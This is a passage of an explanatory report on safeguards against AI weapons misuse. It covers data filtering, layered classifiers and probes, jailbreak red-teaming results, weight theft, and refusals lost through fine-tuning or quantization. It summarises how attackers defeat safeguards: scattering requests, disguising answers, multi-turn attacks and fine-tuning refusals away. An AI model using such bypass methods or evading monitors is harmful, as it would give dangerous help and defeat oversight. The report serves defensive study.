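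Not all results agree. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomes the agreement between his team's findings and Anthropic's, but says they are harder to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. In July 2026, Thinking Machines still described using data curation to reduce specialized dangerous knowledge as an active research question.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data deprives every user of it, including vaccine researchers. Some developers would prefer to train a single model, remove its hazardous abilities before publishing the weights, and keep those abilities in a hosted version for vetted users.

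*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) isolates hazardous knowledge by giving the model a core for general knowledge and separate modules for restricted subjects. Labels on the training data determine which parts each example can change. Ordinary text trains the core, while text about a restricted subject trains that subject's module. Switching off a module should remove the model's ability in that subject and leave its other abilities intact.

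*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a related method, Selective Gradient Masking, which confines a subject to designated weights and doesn't need perfect labels. When hazardous text slipped through without a label, little of what the model learned from it leaked into the other weights, whereas a filter that misses the same text lets the model learn it. The method also withstood harmful fine-tuning better than unlearning did, but it made training less efficient.

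The tests of Selective Gradient Masking were small. One used an artificial dataset in two languages, and the other removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, Wikipedia made up less than 1% of the text used to train each *Deep Ignorance* model. No one yet knows whether the separation would hold in a model large enough to help with a weapon. The developer would also have to keep the hazardous module secret, because anyone who stole it could presumably add it back to the published model.

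### Giving the model the missing text

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

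This matters because many AI systems can search the web or read a user's files. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if its user could find and read the same document. That is true of their test, whose questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. Their argument is less reassuring for a long project, in which the model might compare dozens of papers, explain their terminology and work out why an experiment failed. The test measured only whether models could extract an answer, so it doesn't show how much they could help with such a project.

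This weakness can be useful in a hosted model. The developer could give vetted scientists access to a library of sensitive documents and withhold it from everyone else, without training a second model. Users of an open-weight model decide for themselves which documents it can read.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

Filtering requires separating hazardous material from useful material, which is difficult even in biology. It usually lowers a model's performance most in the harmless subject closest to the filtered one. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical text slightly reduced biology scores but had no effect on more distant subjects.

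The harmless subjects closest to offensive hacking are programming and defensive security. Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both start with finding the flaw and understanding what an attacker could do with it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model, notes that strong coding ability may also let a model automate offensive or defensive cybersecurity tasks. Removing everything that teaches a model to find flaws would therefore damage abilities that many customers want, but removing only ready-made attack software would leave most of the underlying skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an unsolved problem.

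Hacking skill may also be easier to add later. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven people trained open-weight models to be better at coding and cybersecurity. The team assembled 164,269 recorded task attempts, including 136,092 from security and hardware exercises. Much of the feedback on software can be automated, because a system can run a program and check whether an attack worked. Testing a biological procedure takes a laboratory and much more time.

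A developer could therefore reasonably give a well-tested filter some credit for reducing biological risk and almost none for reducing cyber risk. If a model is dangerous in both domains, filtering its biology data doesn't make its weights safe to publish.

### Released models that used filtering

Some developers have released models trained on filtered data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

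"Filtering" can mean very different things in model documentation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information, and says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content by 2025, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

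Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much a filter reduces residual risk. A developer could find out by fine-tuning the model on the missing material, then giving it relevant documents and measuring its abilities. OpenAI didn't do that fine-tuning with gpt-oss. The protein study is a step toward such a test. It trained models of several sizes with different filters and measured how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability. A developer could compare that amount with the computing likely attackers could obtain.

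## Hardening a hosted model against bypass

Data filtering and tamper-resistance training must keep working after an attacker has the model's weights. Attackers can't remove the safeguards around a hosted model, but they can search for a request that gets past all of them.

### The path of a request

Suppose a man with no training in biology opens an account with a hosted model to get help producing a pathogen. The developer's first chance to stop him is at signup, when it may require a payment card or proof of identity and reject people it has already banned. These checks make a ban harder to get around, but they don't identify first-time offenders, and people can steal accounts or buy access from a reseller.

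An input classifier checks each request before the model answers. It catches openly harmful requests and familiar jailbreaks, but may miss a request that an attacker has disguised or spread over several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 hosted models. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with a single message and 73% of the time when the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern, but a classifier that checks the whole conversation has a better chance of detecting where it is heading.

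If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse. This layer adds almost nothing to the running cost, but it is weak on its own. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that low-skill attackers could bypass them 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

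If the model starts to answer, the developer can check its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it writes. These numbers partly reflect what the answer is about, so disguising the words may help an attacker less than it would against a check on the text. The check can still miss topics or disguises unlike those in its training examples. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also recommends monitoring the reasoning that many models write before their final answer, because it may reveal harmful content that the model then encodes in that answer.

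An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. It can catch a harmful answer even when the request looked innocent, but it can fail if the answer is in a form it can't interpret. Software faults can defeat it too. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated what looked like a successful jailbreak and found a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

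A developer can hand a suspicious conversation to a weaker model instead of refusing to answer. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An innocent user whose conversation is flagged still gets an answer. However, the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model, and an attacker who can see the switch learns that he has set off a filter.

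Later, people or software can review the logs for patterns that don't show up in any single conversation, such as forty small questions that add up to a dangerous project. By then the user has the answers, so the review helps mainly against slow projects. It can also miss someone who spreads their questions over many accounts, and it can't cover conversations that the developer has agreed not to store.

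The last layer is fixing safeguards after someone bypasses them. After the bypass that apparently led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that detects attempts to find software flaws or write code to exploit them, and sends those conversations to Opus 4.8. According to the security company F5, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the known technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

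Developers also have to decide which bypass to repair first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a rating system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system gives a jailbreak 0 to 3 points each for how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The group advises against relying on the draft yet.

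### When layers multiply protection

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that fools every layer. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the undisguised ones. The chance of getting past all three becomes

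0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or 1 in 20.

That is 50 times worse, yet a developer who tested each layer separately would measure the same 10% in both cases.

Sharma and colleagues measured what their layers contributed by rerunning a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break their system:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
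| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because the attackers had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for anything very dangerous. Refusal training prevented hardly any of the remaining harmful answers. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other two layers, so its failures only partly overlapped with theirs.

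A developer can make safeguard layers less likely to fail on the same attacks by having each layer check different information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared two classifiers that read text with a check on the model's internal activity. The two text classifiers' judgments were more alike than those of the internal check and a text classifier. Combining the internal check with one text classifier stopped more attacks than combining both text classifiers, and used less compute.

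### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
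2. The researchers had software translate, reword and disguise this text, so that the classifiers would see many versions of the same content.
3. A model invented new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
4. The researchers added harmless conversations from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like.

When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples, which is faster than collecting real attacks. The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. At every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

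Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attempt (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports got more than six answers at that level, so the prototype did leak some harmful information.

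The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then built a cheaper version focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But the paid attackers never worked on this version, so in 2025 nobody had shown that a system practical to run could also withstand thousands of hours of attack, as the prototype had.

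### The cheaper successor

Further testing found the universal jailbreaks that the first group of attackers had missed. Cunningham and colleagues tested a later version of the two-classifier design with eight questions. In 695,000 queries, testers found 13 serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail. Four of these attacks got all eight answers, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer, which worked because the output classifier didn't receive the request and so couldn't identify what the answer referred to.

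Such disguises can make a model less useful. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Relying on this penalty as a safeguard would be risky, because it disappears as models become more capable, according to research cited by Timm and colleagues.

The new system starts with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made disguises easier to recognize but raised computing costs by half. To reduce this, the researchers split the work into two stages. The first uses a check that needs little computing to screen every exchange, and it passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block the user.

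In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the model's internal values at the current token, and training sets the w's and b. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm. Each training label covers a whole conversation, and some harmful conversations begin innocently, so a naively trained probe would learn to flag harmless openings. To prevent this, the researchers gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored highest for harm, so it could still score the opening as harmless.

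In an example with one of Google's Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. There, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examined them, and the system combined the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

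| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

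The reduction in compute is the clearest result. If it applied to the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead, the new overhead would be under 1%, although that system wasn't identical to the version Cunningham and colleagues used as their baseline. The improvement in refusals is less clear. They compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the rate for their own version of the older design was only 0.073%.

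The evidence that the final system is more robust than the older design is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. If it were as weak as the older design, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

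### Missed attacks and false alarms

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the service blocks an exchange. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks and blocks more innocent people. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. With invented detection rates, two possible settings might compare like this:

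| Setting | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 5,000 (0.05%) |
| Strict | 98 | 100,000 (1%) |

The strict setting stops eight more attacks but blocks 95,000 more harmless conversations, or about 12,000 for each extra attack stopped. That might be a good trade if the attacks could start an epidemic, but a very bad one if they were attempts to get rude jokes. At the prototype's 44% refusal rate, the service would refuse 4.4 million conversations a day.

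Real attacks are so rare that, even at the lenient setting, more than 98% of the 5,090 blocked conversations are harmless. If a developer banned every account after one alarm, almost all the banned users would be innocent. Anyone reviewing the logs will mostly read legitimate conversations about homework and research.

Some users also face more false alarms than the average suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless science requests more often than text classifiers did. If 1% of the 10 million conversations were about biology and all 5,000 false alarms fell on them, biologists would lose 5% of their conversations and other users would lose none. When Fable 5 was new, Understanding AI's writer was switched to the weaker model just for asking "What is protein?", although Anthropic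 soon fixed that case.

Fallback makes these mistakes much less harmful, because a biologist whose question is wrongly flagged gets a slightly worse answer instead of none. The developer can therefore set a stricter threshold than if every alarm ended in a refusal.

### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. According to the summary of a December 2025 talk by AISI's Xander Davies, that time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure, a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The improvement applied to certain kinds of harmful request, and AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

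Seven hours is a great improvement on ten minutes, but one expert could still finish in a working day and then publish the result for everyone else.

More capable models don't automatically resist jailbreaks better. Davies found that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097). The gains in resistance seem to come from developers' work on safeguards, and attackers keep improving too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI's red-teaming of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic also revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Neither result includes a time comparable to the seven-hour figure, so they can't be used to update it.

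### The same attacks on four companies' models

Developers usually test their own safeguards with their own methods, so the results are hard to compare. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard based on the same attacks against flagship models from four companies. The tests covered five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. They narrowed the list in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

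| Stage | Harmful requests per domain | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

A combination that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. An answer to a single request counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details that graders looked for.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
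|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in these tests, which is reassuring because Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8. But newer models aren't always safer, since random attacks found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

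FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The technical report supports only the narrower claim that $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Even the expert had no attack that was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The dollar figures are also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

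The gap between the companies is too large for grading errors to explain. When checked against human grades, the automated graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks was probably higher. The graders didn't check whether the answers were scientifically accurate. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have done better because FAR.AI had found serious weaknesses in their earlier models and worked with them on fixes. Their customers benefit from those fixes, but a different tester might find different weaknesses.

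Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discoverable version of the common jailbreaks in this test should reliably get usable help with the covered weapons or cyberattacks. The standard doesn't require any particular defence, but Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, checks on the model's reasoning and internal activity, and tests of combined attacks. They argue that any developer could meet the standard with published methods that competitors already use. Failing it is therefore evidence of neglect. A model that passes has only been shown to resist familiar attacks that take little effort.

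The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are more expensive but work better against strong defences. In Cisco's tests of adaptive attacks over several turns, Anthropic's models did well by comparison but still failed 11% to 16% of the time. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan, another AI safety testing company, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. By OpenAI's own assessment, its newer GPT-6 Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

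### What "no universal jailbreak found" establishes

An unsuccessful search puts an upper limit on how common jailbreaks are. If each try has a chance p of finding one, the chance of finding none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a search that finds nothing can rule out rates above 3/n with roughly 95% confidence.

For Anthropic's 2026 system, the upper bound of 3/1,736 is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of work. At that rate, 1,000 people as skilled as the testers, each spending 10 hours on it after release, could find about 17. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no successes among 1,000 random attacks means that up to about 0.3% of combinations might work. With 100 million combinations, that could be 300,000 jailbreaks. The true number in each case may be zero, but these tests can't establish that.

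The calculation also assumes that later attackers resemble the testers. Anthropic's paid testers found no attack that got its two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside that program then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A result can also stop applying when the configuration changes. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and about half as often with it on.

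A failed search is still useful evidence, particularly about attackers with less skill and time than the testers. Sharma and colleagues modeled a project with many steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. If the attacker needs ten detailed answers and the chances are independent, his chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. His real chance is probably better, because he might fill a gap from a textbook or another model, and a jailbreak that works for one step often works for the next.

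In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5 added successes a year, a hosted model was acceptable if at most 10% of attackers got past its safeguards. If testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, that figure would be believable on the day of release. It would stay believable only if the developer kept testing and could fix a published bypass within weeks.

### When customers can fine-tune the model

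Customers can use fine-tuning services to remove a hosted model's refusals. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the organization's research included removing safeguards from proprietary models this way. If the three layers in the earlier calculation failed independently, losing one would raise the share of attacks that get through from 0.1% to 1%.

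The developer can screen customers' training examples and reject harmful ones. This stops careless attackers, but harmless-looking examples can also weaken refusals, so the developer should test every altered model before deploying it. It can also limit how much training a customer may do and add its own examples of refusals to the training data. Tamper-resistance training may also help, since screening should leave few harmful examples for the model to withstand.

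When customers can fine-tune a hosted model, text classifiers are the most important defence because customers can't retrain them. The classifiers still need new tests, since a customer might train the model to answer in a form that the output classifier doesn't recognize. Probes need even more attention because fine-tuning changes the internal values they read, so a probe that worked on the original model may give wrong results on the altered one. A developer that can't check each altered model can offer fine-tuning only on models that would be acceptable without safeguards, or only to customers whose identity and purpose it has verified.

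### When someone steals the weights

Theft is worse than a fine-tuning attack because it also removes the safeguards outside the model. In the running example, the developer of the hosted model had to be at least 94% confident in its safeguards. By the same calculation, the chance that stolen weights circulate throughout the year must stay below about 6%. A government that stole the weights might keep them to itself, which would limit the number of attackers but give the model to an attacker with far more resources than a novice.

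Developers can encrypt stored weights, give very few employees access, require two people to approve any copy, and isolate the machines that run the model. OpenAI adopted stricter isolation and encrypted its saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but they must be decrypted for the model to run, so an intruder who controls the running machine may still be able to copy them. Special hardware can keep the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip, which makes them harder to copy.

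The size of the weights also makes them harder to steal. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Answers are only text, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves its servers. At 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights would take about 32 days, during which the developer could notice and cut the connection. An employee could avoid that limit by carrying the weights out on a drive, so physical security matters too.

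These defences must improve as the models they protect become more capable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model that can do this is a more attractive target, and attackers with access to a similar model may be better able to steal it. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data would still offer some protection after a theft, which is a reason to do it even if the developer never intends to publish the weights.

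## Accidental loss of safeguards and accidental misuse

Safeguards can disappear without an attack, for example when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on harmless data or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. The original developer's safety tests no longer apply to the altered model, and the company might not notice the loss of safeguards.

### Harmless fine-tuning

The best-known evidence of accidental loss comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 7B on public datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary text tasks, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains tasks involving images. They trained on each dataset once, using the officially recommended settings for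 Llama 2.

They then sent the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many got a 5, the most harmful grade.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
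| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate fine-tuning did much more damage; 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8%. But the accidental losses were large considering how ordinary the training was, and more aggressive training settings made them larger. Refusals about malware and fraud weakened more than most, so an average across categories can understate the loss in the one that matters to a particular product.

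The problem persists in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 examples from Alpaca. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 6% to 75% for Llama and from 7% to 64% for Qwen. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. In versions first trained on about 10,000 additional refusals, the share rose from 0% to 60% and 68%.

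These increases are probably larger than a careful company would see, because Guo and colleagues trained more aggressively than Qi and colleagues did. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 14 percentage points, which a company would probably notice. But Qwen's score fell by less than 5 points, so a company that checked only general knowledge could easily have missed the loss of Qwen's refusals.

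The evidence from published products is more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall difference in safety. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often. The type of training data also seems to matter. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that mathematics and programming data reduced safety less than harmful data did, although these smaller losses grew with longer training.

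A company therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning has or hasn't weakened the model's refusals. Screening the training data for harmful text won't show whether it has, because the data contains none.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation for why training on harmless data can weaken safeguards is that a few unusual examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful training would. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. The model still complied with 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after training on random examples. Unusual examples can worsen the loss of safeguards, but they aren't necessary for it.

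Guo and colleagues argue instead that the fine-tuned model still recognizes a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They measured this at the first word of the answer:

refusal margin = score of the likeliest refusing word − score of the likeliest complying word

The model tends to refuse when the margin, meaning the score of refusing words minus the score of complying words, is positive. After harmless fine-tuning, refusing words still scored highly in the later layers, but complying words scored higher. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost margin.

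That last result is weak evidence for the explanation, because the final layer's state feeds almost directly into the word scores, so copying it should restore the margin wherever in the model the damage occurred. The ease of restoring refusals is better evidence. Making one damaged Llama version begin its answers with an apology, without changing its weights, cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 60% to 2%. On another version, the same step cut it only from 86% to 35%.

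*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly found that models that process speech could still detect harmful requests after they stopped refusing them. If refusals usually fail this way, a company can repair them with little effort once it knows they have failed.

### Compression and merging

Many people shrink a model before they run it by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The resulting rounding errors can affect whether the model refuses a request.

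*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a small Qwen model that refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote one after 4-bit compression. The paper also warns that pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, can remove much of the safety training. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites research in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals, and in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

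Stronger compression seems riskier. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), reducing three models to 3 bits made them give stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions on which they had shown no bias before. This failure differs from a lost refusal, but it also comes from losing behavior that developers had trained into the model.

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that, after quantization, models recovered up to 83% of the information they had been trained to forget. If a developer had relied on unlearning to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, a company could accidentally restore some of it by quantizing the model to fit on a smaller machine.

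Operators can cause similar problems without changing the weights. While a model runs, it keeps a working memory of the conversation called the KV cache, which operators often compress to save space. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested 11 models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Safety collapsed abruptly, at 6 bits for the most fragile model and only at 2 bits for the most robust. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't reveal the collapse. An operator who relied on it could switch to a new model, keep the old compression setting and lose the safeguards without warning.

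Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually to get the skills of each in one model. Tse and colleagues list merging, fine-tuning, pruning and quantization among the changes that safeguards in the weights would have to survive. They say that current safeguards typically fail across this range of changes, but they give no separate figures for merging. Merging a cautious model with a less cautious one would probably weaken the cautious model's refusals, but a company would have to test the merged model to find out.

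### What gets lost downstream

Several groups often work on a model before it reaches a user. For example, one group fine-tunes it, another compresses the result, and a third builds a product. The model's abilities are in its weights, so they carry over at each step, but warnings and restrictions carry over only if each group copies them into its own documentation.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They examined 2.1 million public model pages on Hugging Face and traced the descendants of 1,916 original models whose licenses restricted harmful uses. Visible evidence of the restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps:

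share still showing restrictions ≈ 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

By this formula, about 59% of models would still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The researchers also found that an outsider could tell from public documents which restrictions applied 38% of the time for models one step from the original, and 9% of the time for models seven steps away.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads were of models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes, so the safeguards lost in the first round matter most.

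Merging models also adds some confusion about licenses. Of the merged models that combined restricted and unrestricted parents, 6.6% had a permissive license, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents with known terms were all restricted. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues caution that the age of the models might explain part of it.

Many models have no usage restrictions to lose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined used permissive open-source licenses, which it describes as incompatible with restrictions on use.

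A license restriction helps honest companies avoid accidental misuse, though it won't stop a criminal. If a developer's license forbids using its model for medical decisions, a clinic that sees the restriction can choose another model. If the clinic downloads a compressed copy that omits the restriction, it may never know there was a problem, even though the omission doesn't end anyone's legal obligations.

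Tse and colleagues point out that fixes to open-weight models work only if downstream developers adopt them. Adopting a fix may take considerable work. A company that has fine-tuned and compressed its copy would have to repeat both steps on the corrected version and test the result. Products that share a base model may all keep the same flaw for years.

Downstream companies may also leave out a screening model, a classifier that a developer publishes for others to run alongside its weights. They may do so to save memory or because it blocks too many legitimate requests, and the developer cannot count how many do. Hosted models can also run without screening, as happened in 133 million contractor chats at Anthropic.

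### Preserving and repairing refusals

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) identifies two basic ways to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. A company can mix examples of safe behavior into its training data or keep the weights close to those of the original model.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of the most harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples to the dataset lowered the rate only to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

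A common way to limit changes to the weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Companies already use it because it is cheap. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it almost eliminated the damage from 100 harmless examples, but it was less effective with 5,000:

| Model and training method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
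|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

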